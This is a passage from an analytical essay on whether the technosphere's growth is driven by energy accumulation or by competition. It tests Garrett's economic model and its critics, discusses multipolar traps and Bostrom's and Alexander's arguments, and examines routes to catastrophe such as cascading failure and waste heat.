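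To measure how much civilisation has built, Garrett adds up the world's inflation-adjusted economic output for each of the past two thousand years. His hypothesis is that the current rate of energy use, a, is proportional to this running total, C, so that a = λC, where λ (lambda) is a constant. For 1970 to 2005 he found λ to be 9.7 ± 0.3 milliwatts per 1990 dollar. He stated that the framework is false if λ is not constant.

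Since C grows each year by that year's output, P, its growth rate is P/C. With λ constant, energy use has to grow at the same rate, which Garrett put at 2.1% a year in 2005. Carbon emissions then grow at this rate minus the rate at which the carbon released per unit of energy falls. To hold emissions steady, people would have had to cut the carbon released per unit of energy by 2.1% a year, but it had been falling by 0.29% a year. Garrett equates the required cut with adding about 300 gigawatts of carbon-free power every year, or roughly one nuclear plant a day.

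Garrett also concludes that energy efficiency speeds up energy use, because a more efficient civilisation grows faster. The economist W. Stanley Jevons made a similar argument about coal in 1865. Economists agree that increased use offsets some of the energy saved, for example when people drive an efficient car further. But Garrett acknowledges that they have not agreed on how to measure the effect worldwide.

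His model allows people more influence than its reputation suggests. He treats population and living standards as responses to the growth of the whole system, but says it is not yet clear whether this also applies to the carbon content of energy. A government could therefore lower emissions by replacing coal plants with nuclear ones without contradicting his equations. In a 2014 paper, *Long-run evolution of the global economy*, he also let the growth rate vary. Discoveries of energy reserves raise it, while depletion and natural disasters lower it.

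Haff cites this work as progress in understanding the technosphere. *Lotka's wheel and the long arm of history* (Garrett, Grasselli and Keen, 2022) extended the record to 2019. As one of its referees, Haff (2021) recommended publication. He saw the accumulated total as a single quantity that strongly constrains what the technosphere can do next.

### Why the ratio could be steady anyway

A running total changes slowly, so its ratio to another slowly growing quantity can easily look constant. If energy use a grows at a rate h, its ratio to the running total C grows at h − P/C, so the ratio stays level whenever h happens to be close to P/C.

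Garrett puts P/C at 1.4% in 1970, so the accumulated total was about 71 times that year's output. From 1970 to 2005, output grew by 2.88% a year on average and energy use by 1.87%. The table below starts from this total, with output and energy use growing independently at these two constant rates.

| Year | Yearly output | Accumulated output | Energy use | Energy ÷ accumulated output | Energy ÷ yearly output |
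|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1980 | 133 | 116 | 121 | 104 | 90 |
| 1990 | 178 | 138 | 145 | 105 | 82 |
| 2000 | 237 | 167 | 175 | 105 | 74 |
| 2005 | 274 | 185 | 192 | 104 | 70 |

Energy per unit of accumulated output stays within about 5% of its starting value. The arithmetic doesn't guarantee this, since the ratio would have fallen by 23% if energy had grown by only 1% a year. Garrett did find that energy and accumulated output grew at nearly equal average rates over 36 years. But this is closer to one coincidence than to 36 separate confirmations, because each year adds only 1.4% to 2.1% to accumulated output. He corrected his margin of error for the similarity of neighbouring years, but such a correction can't show that one trend causes the other.

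Garrett's forecasts aren't conclusive either. Starting from figures for 1990, his model predicted the average growth of energy use over the next 15 years to within 0.1 percentage points a year, but he reports that extending earlier trends did about as well.

A better test is a period in which the two growth rates diverge. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reported in its *Global Energy Review 2025* that world energy demand grew by an average of 1.3% a year from 2013 to 2023. If accumulated output was still growing by at least 2.1% a year, the ratio would have fallen by about 8% over that decade, well outside Garrett's original margin of 3%. Garrett, Grasselli and Keen still call it nearly constant up to 2019. Both findings can be true of the same data, since a ratio that rises for twenty years and then falls back has a nearly flat trend line.

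### Garrett and his critics

*Psychohistory revisited* (Cullenward, Schipper and colleagues, 2011) was the first published criticism, and *Climatic Change* printed it directly after Garrett's paper. Much of the later argument took place in the open review of Hanley's submission, *Critique of 'Lotka's wheel and the long arm of history'* (2025). The editors rejected the submission, partly because they found it unclear, but the review records several objections and Garrett's replies.

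Andrew Jarvis objected to adding up two thousand years of very uncertain output figures. Garrett answered that early output was so small that even large errors in it barely affect the total, and that more than two-thirds of the increase has come since 1970. That is a good answer for the recent ratio. Blair Fix, one of the referees, doubted that the figures mean much. Economists infer the quantity of production from flows of money and have to correct for inflation, which is hard to define for periods when most people rarely used money.

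Jarvis also objected that the running total never subtracts what has decayed. A Roman road counts towards C at its full value even if nothing is left of it. Garrett replied that inflation already accounts for decay, because it lowers the value of what people produced earlier. This reply is weak because a price index measures what shoppers pay for goods, and a bridge can rust through while prices hold steady.

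Hanley (2025), in *Toward better understanding of energy in economics*, argues that λ cannot be constant because it is an average over more than 359 million firms whose efficiency keeps changing. But an average can stay level while its parts change, as the average age in a school does. Hanley also reasons from energy per dollar of *yearly* output, which everyone agrees has fallen, whereas Garrett's constant concerns the accumulated total. Hanley's reconstructed data are more interesting because they show much lower energy use before the industrial age than Garrett assumed, and a ratio that drifts even after 1970. The paper is a single-author preprint and its reconstruction needs independent checking, but the later drift agrees with the slowdown in energy growth.

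If the model's central equation, a = λC, holds with a constant λ, yearly output must equal the yearly rise in energy use divided by λ. A rise of 0.3 TW corresponds to about 31 trillion 1990 dollars of output. With no rise, real output would be zero, even if shops and factories stayed busy. Garrett argues that all their activity would go into making up for decay, and that inflation would cancel its value. World energy use fell in 2009 and 2020, but real output did not drop to zero in either year. Garrett can reply that the relation holds only on average, but then testing it would require a long plateau in energy use.

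### The economy as a superorganism

The American writer Nathan Hagens (2020) gives a different account, which includes human motives. *Economics for the future – Beyond the superorganism* describes the world economy as a mindless, energy-hungry "superorganism", a word biologists use for colonies of ants or termites, in which many animals together behave somewhat like one. In Hagens's account, people seek the same feelings of status and security that their ancestors did. They organise in firms and nations to earn a financial surplus, and because earning it usually takes energy, their combined efforts steadily increase the demand for fuel.

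Hagens explains the appeal of fuel by comparing it to muscle. A barrel of oil holds about 1,700 kilowatt-hours of energy. A labourer does about 0.6 kilowatt-hours of work in a day, so matching the barrel would take more than 11 years of working days. Hagens reduces this to about four and a half years because engines turn energy into useful work less efficiently than people do. A barrel costs far less than four and a half years' wages, so any employer who can replace muscle with oil has a reason to do it.

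The term adds money to Haff's and Garrett's accounts, and money connects what people want to the fuel they burn. A factory owner who has borrowed to buy a machine must sell enough to repay the loan with interest, and selling more goods usually means using more energy. Nobody involved has to care about energy use. People who worry about the climate keep the system going too, because they still have mortgages and pensions.

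But the same owner can also earn a surplus by cutting the fuel bill. Which option is more profitable depends on fuel prices and taxes, and governments can change both. The word "superorganism" is misleading here because it suggests one body with one appetite. Like the technosphere, the world economy did not outcompete a population of rivals. Its members also lack the close kinship and shared reproductive interests of ants in a colony, and they regularly sue, tax and go to war with one another. Hagens's chain of motives explains well why energy demand tends to grow, but the biological comparison gives no extra reason to think that people cannot interrupt that chain.

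### What the energy record shows

World energy use roughly quadrupled, from 4.95 TW in 1965 to 20.16 TW in 2024, according to Gurovich (2026) in *Kardashev's Conundrum*. The 2024 value is higher than the 17 TW figure Haff used. If using energy to capture more energy formed a simple feedback loop, growth should have been exponential. An exponential curve rising by 2% a year and a straight line adding 0.244 TW a year both fit the record very well, and Gurovich finds them statistically indistinguishable.

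Extended from the 2024 figure, the exponential reaches about 34 TW in 2050 and the straight line reaches 26.5 TW. On the straight line, percentage growth had slowed from more than 4% a year in the 1960s to 1.2% by 2024. Readers interested in the technosphere can set aside Gurovich's wider conclusions, which come from another single-author preprint and concern the search for alien civilisations and a new unit based on Bitcoin. His comparison of the curves uses public data and simple methods, so others can repeat it.

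Output has grown faster than energy use. By Garrett's own averages, the energy needed per dollar of yearly output fell by about 1% a year from 1970 to 2005, or 30% in all. The IEA reports a similar gap for 2024, when energy demand rose by 2.2% and the world economy grew by just over 3%. Efficiency has therefore slowed the growth of energy use without stopping it. One would expect this if people used part of the energy they saved to consume more, so it can be explained without Garrett's stronger claim that efficiency makes energy use grow faster than it otherwise would.

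Total energy use has fallen in some wealthy places. According to Eurostat, the European Union's primary energy consumption was about 20% lower in 2023 than at its peak in 2006, although the economy had grown. Part of the fall comes from industry moving abroad, so a German household's new washing machine may have been made using Chinese coal, and part of it followed the high gas prices after Russia invaded Ukraine. Still, anyone who proposes a general law that societies maximise their energy use would have to explain why several hundred million people with money to spend used less. This evidence does not count against Garrett's model, which applies only to the world as a whole.

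The European figures are also relevant to what Haff calls the Fundamental Dilemma of the Anthropocene. In his view, human well-being requires ever more energy, both to improve health care and to prepare for disasters, yet no system can keep increasing its energy use indefinitely. (Waste heat alone would eventually set a limit.) He rejects a steady state as a solution because he thinks a society in an unpredictable world has to keep innovating, which takes energy. The claim that well-being requires ever more energy is convincing for countries where hospitals lose power every day, but much less so for Europe, where people kept innovating while they used less energy.

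Data centres are the newest source of demand. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the IEA estimated that they used 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, about 1.5% of the world's total, and that their use had grown by about 12% a year since 2017. It projected about 945 terawatt-hours for 2030. Steady growth between those two figures would mean roughly 545 terawatt-hours in 2026. In its earlier report *Electricity 2024*, the IEA had given a range of 620 to 1,050 terawatt-hours for 2026, including cryptocurrencies. Such a wide range shows how hard it was to forecast demand even two years ahead.

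Spread over a year, 415 terawatt-hours averages 0.047 TW, or about 0.2% of all the energy people used in 2024. The projected increase to 2030 would add about 0.01 TW a year, while world energy use has been rising by 0.244 TW a year. Counting the fuel burned to generate the electricity could double these shares, but data centres would still account for a small part of the growth. They matter far more to local grids, because a single site can need as much power as a city.

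Whether computing and energy supply form a feedback loop depends on what the computing is for. A data centre that streams films uses energy without helping to obtain more, unless its owner spends the profits on new power stations. One that helps engineers find gas or design better solar cells could increase the energy supply directly, much as the steam pump did in coal mines.

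## The view that competition drives the growth

Cheap energy makes growth possible, but it doesn't explain why people who might prefer to work less or burn less fuel so often keep expanding. One explanation is competition. A firm that doesn't grow may lose its customers to one that does, and a country that doesn't grow may become vulnerable to a stronger neighbour. Firms and states can push one another in a direction that none of them chose.

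Competition could also supply the selection missing from Odum's and Haff's accounts, because firms and states within the technosphere compete with each other even though the technosphere as a whole has no rivals.

### The multipolar trap

A multipolar trap arises when competition pushes every party to act in a way that leaves them all worse off. The simplest version, with two players, is called the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two neighbouring countries, A and B, must each decide whether to expand their coal industry. Expanding earns a country 3 units, but the extra smoke takes 2 units from each country.

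| | B holds back | B expands |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets −2, B gets 1 |
| **A expands** | A gets 1, B gets −2 | A gets −1, B gets −1 |

Whatever B does, A is one unit better off if it expands, and the same is true for B. Both therefore expand, even if neither government is greedy or mistaken, and each ends up with −1 instead of the 0 it would have had if both had held back.

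More generally, let g be what a country gains by expanding, h the harm its expansion does to each country (including itself), and n the number of countries. A country benefits from expanding if g is greater than h, but when all countries expand, each is worse off if g is less than n × h. The trap exists when g is between h and n × h, as in the example, where g is 3 and the two limits are 2 and 4. With ten countries and the same harm to each, any gain between 2 and 20 would create a trap, which is one reason shared problems tend to be harder to solve when more parties share them.

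The trap explains one bad decision, but not continuing growth. Suppose two navies start with 100 ships each, and each wants 10% more than the other had last year. Both will have 110 ships after one year and 121 after two, and this positive feedback will double their fleets about every seven years. But if each navy wants only 20 ships plus half the size of the other's fleet, both fleets will shrink to 70 ships, then 55, and eventually settle at 40. Rivalry reinforces itself only when each side reacts strongly enough to the other.

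### Selection by differential growth

Competition can also change the world without anyone reacting to a rival. If two firms start at the same size and one grows at 5% a year while the other grows at 4%, the faster firm's share of their combined size after t years is 1.05^t / (1.05^t + 1.04^t).

| Years | Faster firm's share | Slower firm's share | Growth rate of the two together |
|---|---|---|---|
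| 0 | 50% | 50% | 4.5% |
| 50 | 62% | 38% | 4.6% |
| 100 | 72% | 28% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 95% | 5% | 4.9% |

Neither firm has changed its behaviour, but their combined growth has sped up because the faster one makes up a growing share of the total. An observer might mistake this for growing ambition across the industry. The AI researcher Andrew Critch describes processes like this as agent-agnostic, since they continue regardless of who fills the roles.

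The effect is slow, however, and depends on the gap in growth rates lasting. Few firms keep a lead for a century, and if the two firms swapped growth rates every ten years, neither would gain a lasting advantage. The slower firm also keeps growing, and at 4% a year it reaches 50 times its original size after 100 years. The faster firm's growth would harm it only if the two had to share something limited. In a market of fixed size, the same relative advantage would shrink the slower firm to about a tenth of its original size after 300 years.

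### What competition might remove

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied this reasoning to the distant future in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). Music, jokes, friendship and play may have helped our ancestors survive or find mates, but Bostrom sees no guarantee that they will stay useful. He imagines minds that run on computers and can copy themselves. Minds that spent everything on working and copying themselves would come to outnumber those that still made time for these activities. In another scenario, minds hand over their functions to specialised programs until a complex, productive economy remains with nobody conscious in it.

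Bostrom offers these as possibilities rather than forecasts. If keeping hobbies lowers annual growth by one percentage point, the table above shows how quickly minds with hobbies would fall behind. Whether they would also die out depends on how soon resources run short. He proposes a worldwide policy that changes which traits are an advantage, for example by taxing minds that do nothing but multiply. Under certain conditions, he sees this as the only remedy.

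The American psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander applied the idea to everyday life in his 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*, named after an ancient god to whom people were said to sacrifice their children. One of his examples is the competition for houses near good schools. Parents take second jobs to outbid one another, but the number of such houses stays the same, so families end up with roughly the same homes and less time together. He argues more generally that when people can gain an advantage by giving up something they value, those who do so prosper and the rest must copy them or fail. Eventually everyone has given it up and no one has an advantage.

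Alexander gives four reasons why life has not already become much worse: societies have resources to spare, human bodies limit how hard anyone can be worked, firms and politicians must please customers and voters, and people coordinate through laws and customs. He expects technology to weaken the first three. Robots need no sleep, for instance, and employers who use them instead of people don't have to attract workers. He doubts that ordinary coordination could make up for this, and puts his hope in a superintelligent AI that shares human values.

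Alexander's argument is weakest where it treats competition as nearly perfect. He imagines coffee growers discovering a pesticide that raises yields but makes unsuspecting customers ill, and he assumes they will use it. Zvi Mowshowitz disputes this in *Moloch Hasn't Won*. If rivals use the pesticide to cut prices by 3%, a grower whose costs are 90% of the original price can refuse it, match the cut and still make a profit of about 7%. A grower whose costs are 98% of the original price would make a loss. How much people must sacrifice to stay in business therefore depends on their profit margins, which vary a great deal between industries.

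Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects instead to Alexander's picture of human motives, and suggests that assuming people are 95% selfish rather than 100% would help. This can be checked against one of Alexander's examples, in which a lake has 1,000 fish farms and each unfiltered farm lowers the monthly income of every farm by $1. A filter costs $300 a month. An owner who switches it off saves $300, loses $1 and costs the other owners $999 in total. If being 95% selfish means valuing a neighbour's dollar at five cents, the owner counts that harm as only about $50, so switching off is still worthwhile. The owner would have to value a neighbour's dollar at about 30 cents to keep the filter running.

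A slightly kind owner will therefore make only small sacrifices for the others. But even a completely selfish owner has a reason to vote for a law requiring every farm to use a filter, because each farm loses $1,000 a month to pollution if none of them use filters and only the $300 running cost if they all do.

### Competition between states

Critics use the term "technological determinism" for the idea that technology follows its own course and shapes society. The political scientist Allan Dafoe tried to make the idea more useful in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). His typology distinguishes claims about how independently technology develops from claims about how strongly it shapes society. He also argues that how well such claims hold depends on the scale at which one looks. A historian of one factory can be right that people argued over designs and chose between them, even though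 a comparison of continents over several centuries shows that most states ended up with railways and modern armies.

Dafoe explains the large-scale pattern by what he calls military–economic adaptationism. Societies that use technology to become richer or stronger tend to conquer or outgrow the others, or the others copy them to avoid that fate. People can still choose a different path but may not be able to stay on it. This partly answers Winner's question "What governs?", since a government's rivals limit its choices whoever is in office.

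Some systematic evidence supports this mechanism. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad note that states rely overwhelmingly on technology invented abroad, so leaders' willingness to adopt it matters a great deal. They find that over the past two centuries, countries adopted new technology faster when power was less concentrated in a few states, and they argue that this was because leaders had more reason to fear attack or coercion. The cause is hard to isolate because periods with different balances of power also differ in other ways, such as how much countries trade. But the result is what one would expect if Dafoe's account were right, and there is no reason to expect it from a theory based on energy alone.

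The nineteenth century also shows that competitive pressure can take a long time to work. China and Japan faced similar threats from Western powers. Japan's new government began remaking the economy and army after 1868, while fundamental economic change came to China about three decades later. *Best Practices and Elite Belief* (2025) notes that the Qing dynasty had inherited a large, populous and wealthy country, so China had the means to change. It lost a war to Britain in 1842 and another to Japan in 1895, yet the dynasty lasted until 1912. Competition made it dangerous to resist change, but Chinese officials could still do so for decades. The two countries look like evidence for Dafoe's mechanism over a century, but over thirty years their governments' decisions explain more than competition does.

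### When competition stops driving growth

The competition view has an advantage over the accounts based on size or energy because it includes both a cause of the growth and the conditions under which that cause stops working. The example of the two coal countries shows four of these conditions.

- **Weak rivalry.** If expanding earned a country less than 2 units, neither would do it.
- **Enforceable agreements.** A fine of more than 1 unit for expanding would make holding back the better choice for both.
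- **A single authority.** A government in charge of both countries would compare their combined results, which are 0 if neither expands, −1 if one does and −2 if both do, and would choose 0.
- **Cheap monitoring.** Suppose the countries choose again every year, and each has promised to hold back as long as the other does. A country that breaks the promise gains 1 unit a year until its neighbour notices and expands too, and then loses 1 unit a year. If the neighbour notices within a year, cheating soon becomes a bad bargain. If it takes ten years, many politicians will have left office before the losses start.

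Japan met most of these conditions for about two centuries. In the late sixteenth century its warring lords made and used guns in large numbers. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from the early 1600s, licensed gun-making. Many of the makers worked in a few towns, which made them easy to watch, and no foreign power was threatening to invade. Lords still kept stocks of guns and farmers used them against wild boar, although popular accounts sometimes claim that the Japanese gave guns up. But the race to improve them largely stopped, and matchlocks were still in common use in the nineteenth century.

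The first condition failed in 1853, when American warships arrived and demanded that Japan open its ports. The shogun's government had no fleet that could turn them away. Within twenty years a new government had introduced conscription and opened a railway. The shoguns' authority had allowed them to end the arms race within Japan, but it did not extend to the countries building steam-powered warships.

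British factory law shows what monitoring can do when an authority already exists. An 1819 law limited children's working hours in cotton mills but left enforcement to local magistrates, and mill owners widely ignored it. Owners who obeyed had to compete with others who did not. An 1833 law set up paid inspectors with the power to enter mills. At first only four inspectors covered several thousand mills, and many parents and owners lied about children's ages. Even so, breaking the law became riskier, which left owners who obeyed at less of a disadvantage. The mills kept competing and the industry kept growing, so people can block one way of competing without ending competition.

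A world authority could in principle do the same everywhere, but it would bring its own danger. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom uses "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making body at the highest level, and warns that if it went bad, a whole civilisation would go bad with it. In a divided world, other states may overtake one with a ruinous economic system, which limits the damage. Rivalry causes some mistakes but corrects others, which a singleton would need another way to correct. Its leaders might also still face competition, since even a dictator needs generals and officials who might prefer someone else.

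### Rivalry as a common source of risk

Daniel Schmachtenberger, an American writer on risks to civilisation, extends the argument from growth to catastrophe. According to an outline on the website Civilization Emerging, almost all catastrophic risks share the same underlying causes, called "generator functions". One of these is win-lose competition combined with technology that grows exponentially in power. The danger grows as weapons improve, even if the rivalry becomes no more intense. Two villages fighting with clubs can do only limited damage, but two states fighting for the same reasons with nuclear weapons may destroy each other and much else.

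On this view, treating risks one at a time can only delay catastrophe, because a ban on one weapon leaves rivals with a reason to develop the next. This is a useful warning, and the multipolar trap explains why it might be true. The outline also makes the stronger claim that catastrophes are inevitable while the causes remain, but it gives no probabilities or dates. A small yearly chance of disaster adds up to near certainty only if it doesn't keep falling, and people may be able to reduce it without ending rivalry.

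The outline also lists dangers that competition does not cause, including volcanoes, asteroids and solar storms. Competition can still affect the damage they do, for example if electricity companies under pressure to cut costs do not protect their transformers against a solar storm. For such risks, competition is one reason why societies are vulnerable. The proposed cause fits arms races much better, because competition also produces the danger itself.

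### Whether cooperation is selected too

Competition can favour cooperation as well as ruthlessness. Suppose a country with honest courts and clean water grows at 5% a year, while a lawless neighbour grows at 4%. As with the two firms, the difference compounds, and the lawful country's share of their combined output keeps rising. Firms also depend on many people agreeing to work together, and a state whose people fight one another is unlikely to win many wars. The many regulations in rich and powerful countries would be hard to explain if competition had rewarded only those who sacrificed everything else to it.

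The usual reply is that selection for cooperation rarely reaches the global scale in time. Selection favours cooperation inside groups that have rivals, but the world as a whole has no rivals. Cooperation within a group can even intensify rivalry between groups, as when a state uses efficiently collected taxes to buy warships. Selection is also slow. A lead of one percentage point took a century to turn an equal split into 72 to 28. In that time, a technosphere that kept doubling every 20 years would grow 32-fold.

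People can, however, copy a good rule or foresee a danger without waiting for selection, though even this can take a long time, as it did with leaded petrol. American companies began selling it in 1923, and the deaths of several workers made its dangers public the following year. It still spread around the world, which suggests that Mowshowitz is too confident that poisons get noticed and removed. The phase-out needed no world government. Rich countries began it in the 1970s, and Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars in 2021, 98 years after sales began.

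Lead was also a comparatively easy case, because much of the harm fell on the country that burned the petrol. Each government could protect its own children whatever its neighbours did, so countries weren't in a multipolar trap. Where most of the harm falls on other countries, a government has much less reason to act alone, and the outcome depends on whether states can make and enforce agreements.

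## How a runaway technosphere could bring global catastrophe

Writers who expect the technosphere's growth to end in catastrophe describe at least five routes to it: waste, the speed of change, dependence on systems that can fail, dangerous inventions and waste heat. Each route requires several steps, so its probability is easy to overestimate. If a route has five steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance that all five happen is only about 33%.

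The chains can also lead to different outcomes. A collapse is a large and lasting loss of population and of the institutions and infrastructure that supported it. The city of Rome shrank from perhaps a million inhabitants in the second century to some tens of thousands in the sixth, but it survived and is now larger than it was in antiquity. Even if a collapse is likely, extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects may not be.

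### Waste

The Earth gains almost no matter from space, so any large system that lasts has to reuse its materials. When a leaf falls, fungi and bacteria break it down and the tree takes up the nutrients again. According to Ribeiro Mendes, Haff argued in 2013 that the technosphere resembles the Earth's natural spheres in many ways but does little recycling. For example, the United Nations' *Global E-waste Monitor* (2024) found records of proper recycling for less than a quarter of the 62 million tonnes of electronic goods that people threw away in 2022.

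Haff cites the Great Oxidation Event of about 2.4 billion years ago as a warning. Microbes called cyanobacteria released oxygen as a waste product of photosynthesis. Iron in the sea and gases from volcanoes absorbed it for a very long time, but eventually they could no longer absorb all of it. Oxygen then built up in the air and poisoned many of the microbes alive at the time. Other organisms later evolved ways to use this waste as a resource, but too late to save those microbes.

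On this route, production creates waste faster than people or nature can remove it. The waste damages the soil, water or climate that people rely on, until the technosphere can no longer support them. Ribeiro Mendes adds that since humanity cannot survive without the technosphere, an unsustainable technosphere puts the species at risk.

To show how fast waste is building up, he multiplies New York's 20 million tons a year by the roughly 30 cities expected to have 10 million inhabitants or more, and gets over 1 trillion tons a year. The correct answer is 600 million tons, less than a thousandth of that. The World Bank's *What a Waste 2.0* (2018) put the whole world's household and commercial rubbish at about 2 billion tonnes a year.

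The mistake does not refute his argument, because weight is a poor guide to harm. Factories never made much more than a million tonnes a year of CFCs, gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, yet CFCs thinned the ozone layer around the planet. Carbon dioxide fits the argument best. People release nearly 40 billion tonnes a year from fossil fuels, faster than anything removes it, and it is changing the climate in which farmers grow the world's food.

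The weakest step in the argument is the last, from unsustainability to catastrophe. A practice is unsustainable if people cannot continue it forever, but they don't necessarily die when it stops. A town that burns wood faster than its forest grows back may freeze, or it may switch to coal. Ribeiro Mendes adopts a scheme that rates risks by scope, intensity and probability, but he never estimates the probability. He also writes that humans created the problem and only they can solve it, so by his own account the outcome is still open.

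### Speed

Haff's Fundamental Dilemma is that well-being requires ever more energy, but no system can increase its energy use forever. In Haff's account, more energy brings more new technology, which brings more side effects, such as fake news, mass surveillance, cyber weapons, the spread of new pathogens and climate change. If these side effects outpace people's ability to adapt, people can no longer do the work that keeps the technosphere running, and it can no longer sustain them.

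Whether serious side effects eventually pile up depends on whether they grow faster than institutions' capacity to deal with them. Suppose 50 appear each year and institutions can deal with 100. If the number of side effects grows by 3% a year and capacity grows by 2%, problems will start to pile up after about 71 years. If both grow by 3% a year, institutions will always have enough capacity.

Haff thinks people will fall behind because of their biological limits. No one can read a thousand safety reports in a day, but a large agency with better instruments can deal with more of them than a small one. Responses have sometimes become much faster. The mumps vaccine of the 1960s took about four years to develop, while regulators authorised the first covid-19 vaccines within a year of the virus's genetic sequence becoming public. But knowing about a danger doesn't guarantee a quick response,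 as with leaded petrol, which stayed on sale for 98 years. Haff's claim that side effects will outpace responses is therefore the step that most needs evidence. He gives examples of side effects but doesn't measure how quickly they appear or how quickly people respond.

Michael Wong and Stuart Bartlett proposed a more mathematical version in 2022, which they called "asymptotic burnout". *The Grass of the Universe* (Likavčan, 2025) explains that it concerns societies whose population and energy use are on course to become infinite in a finite time. Exponential growth never gets there, but growth that speeds up enough as the system gets larger does. For example, if a quantity x starts at 1 and grows at a rate of 0.02x² a year, it doubles in 25 years, then in 12.5, then in 6.25, and would become infinite after 50. Since nothing real can become infinite, the society must change course or break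 down. Wong and Bartlett think a society could avoid or survive one such crisis, but that repeated crises make collapse more likely.

World energy use has not followed the burnout curve. Its doubling time has been getting longer since the 1960s, according to Gurovich's straight-line fit. Some other quantity, such as computing power, could still follow the curve, but this would be catastrophic only if its growth strained something people need to live.

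### Dependence and cascading failure

Haff estimates that at most about 10 million people could live without the technosphere. This shows how much people depend on technology as a whole, but a failure that removed all of it, including ploughs and wells, is hard to imagine. About a billion people were alive in 1800, when world energy use was only about 0.7 TW, and about 1.6 billion in 1900, before farmers had synthetic fertiliser. Losing the power grid would not return everyone to the Stone Age, but it might be worse than returning to 1800, because few people now have the draught animals or skills that farmers had then.

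A runaway technosphere could bring catastrophe by linking more systems as it grows. Power stations need computers to run, the computers need electricity, and water pumps need both. Competition makes these links riskier because spare parts and backup generators cost money, which rivals may save by going without them. A local fault can then spread, as in the blackout of 2003.

How far a failure spreads depends on k, the average number of further failures that each failure causes. If k is below 1, one initial fault leads to an average of 1/(1 − k) failures, including itself. That average is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when k is 0.9, and 100 when k is 0.99. When k reaches 1, the formula no longer gives a finite number, and one fault may bring down the whole network. Slightly tighter links can therefore make large failures much more common, and a network that has handled small faults for years may be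 close to that point.

Most known cascading failures have stayed within a limited area, and help has come from outside it. In March 1989, a solar storm cut off electricity to 6 million people in Quebec, and engineers restored most of it in about nine hours. To cause a global catastrophe, a failure would have to spread nearly everywhere and last longer than food stocks. World cereal stocks equal roughly 30% of a year's use, or three to four months' supply, and some countries hold far less than others.

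Global catastrophe is the least certain step, though some events could cause it. A much stronger solar storm could damage large transformers in many countries at once, and replacements can take more than a year to build. Nuclear war is the clearest case. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) cites a study by Xia and colleagues (2022), which found that soot from burning cities could disrupt the climate enough to cause famine for over five billion people. A war would have to start first, so dependence on the technosphere would make this disaster larger rather than cause it.

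### Dangerous inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (a mixture of good and bad). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have not drawn one yet, but they cannot un-invent a technology once they have it.

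Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments cannot reliably prevent individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, no one can reliably enforce cooperation between states, and people have a very wide range of motives. He describes four kinds of vulnerability.

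| Type | How devastation happens | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A small group or one person can cause mass destruction | Nuclear weapons that anyone can make from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful states gain by using their most destructive weapons | Nuclear arsenals that make it safe to strike first |
| 2b | A great many people each gain by doing a little damage | A climate far more sensitive to carbon dioxide than the real one |
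| 0 | Nobody knows the technology is dangerous until it is too late | An experiment with an unforeseen runaway effect |

Type 2b is a multipolar trap with a very large number of players. Type 1 depends on how many people would use a weapon if they had it. Even if only one person in a million would, that is about 8,000 people worldwide, so the main protection is that weapons of mass destruction are hard to make. The danger in type 0 is ignorance. In 1954 American physicists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to release about 6 megatons, but it released 15 because they had misjudged how one form of lithium would react.

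This route needs little more than continued invention and weak control. Growth speeds it up by paying for more research. The doubtful step is whether people will invent a "black ball", a technology that devastates civilisation by default, before they can defend against it. If each major invention has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a black ball, the chance of at least one in 1,000 inventions is 63%. If the chance is 1 in a million, it is 0.1%. The record so far can't settle which is closer, partly because only a civilisation that has survived can look back on its record. Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that his hypothesis is false, not that it is true.

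This modest claim is hard to reject because, as Haff points out, future inventions are unpredictable. But inventions can also protect people, and some economists argue that growth lowers the total risk because richer people are more willing to pay for safety. Bostrom's threshold for "devastation" is also well short of extinction. It is the death of 15% of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or a drop of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

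### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat, whether it drives a train or lights a room. At present this heat hardly affects the world's climate. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put it at 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 for the greenhouse gases that people have added. But the heat would keep rising with energy use even if people removed those gases and every power station were nuclear.

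The Earth absorbs about 70% of the sunlight that reaches it, or roughly 121,000 TW. It radiates energy in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature in kelvin, so if waste heat equals a fraction q of absorbed sunlight, the surface warms by about 288 × ((1 + q)^(1/4) − 1) degrees. Balbi and Lingam checked this kind of formula against climate simulations of the United States and western Europe in 2100. The formula gave 0.36 degrees of warming from waste heat, while the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54.

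They use two thresholds. One study they cite found that rapid warming of about 6 degrees might be enough to cause a worldwide collapse of biodiversity. At about 42 degrees, the planet could begin to lose its water to space. The table shows how long it would take to reach each threshold if energy use started at 20 TW and grew by 1% or 2% a year, or by a fixed 0.244 TW a year, as in Gurovich's straight line.

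| Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Warming | Years at 1% | Years at 2% | Years on the straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7 degrees | 410 | 210 | 4,900 |
| 8.6% | 6 degrees | 630 | 320 | 43,000 |
| 72% | 42 degrees | 840 | 420 | 360,000 |
| 100% | 54 degrees | 875 | 440 | 500,000 |

If waste heat grows by 1% a year, it will reach 1% of absorbed sunlight in about 410 years and equal all of it about 465 years later. Changing the source of energy makes little difference. Solar panels mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway, but because they are dark, they also absorb some that would have been reflected back into space. Under ideal conditions, they would add about 30% as much heat as a nuclear station supplying the same power, so using them instead would delay each threshold by about 120 years.

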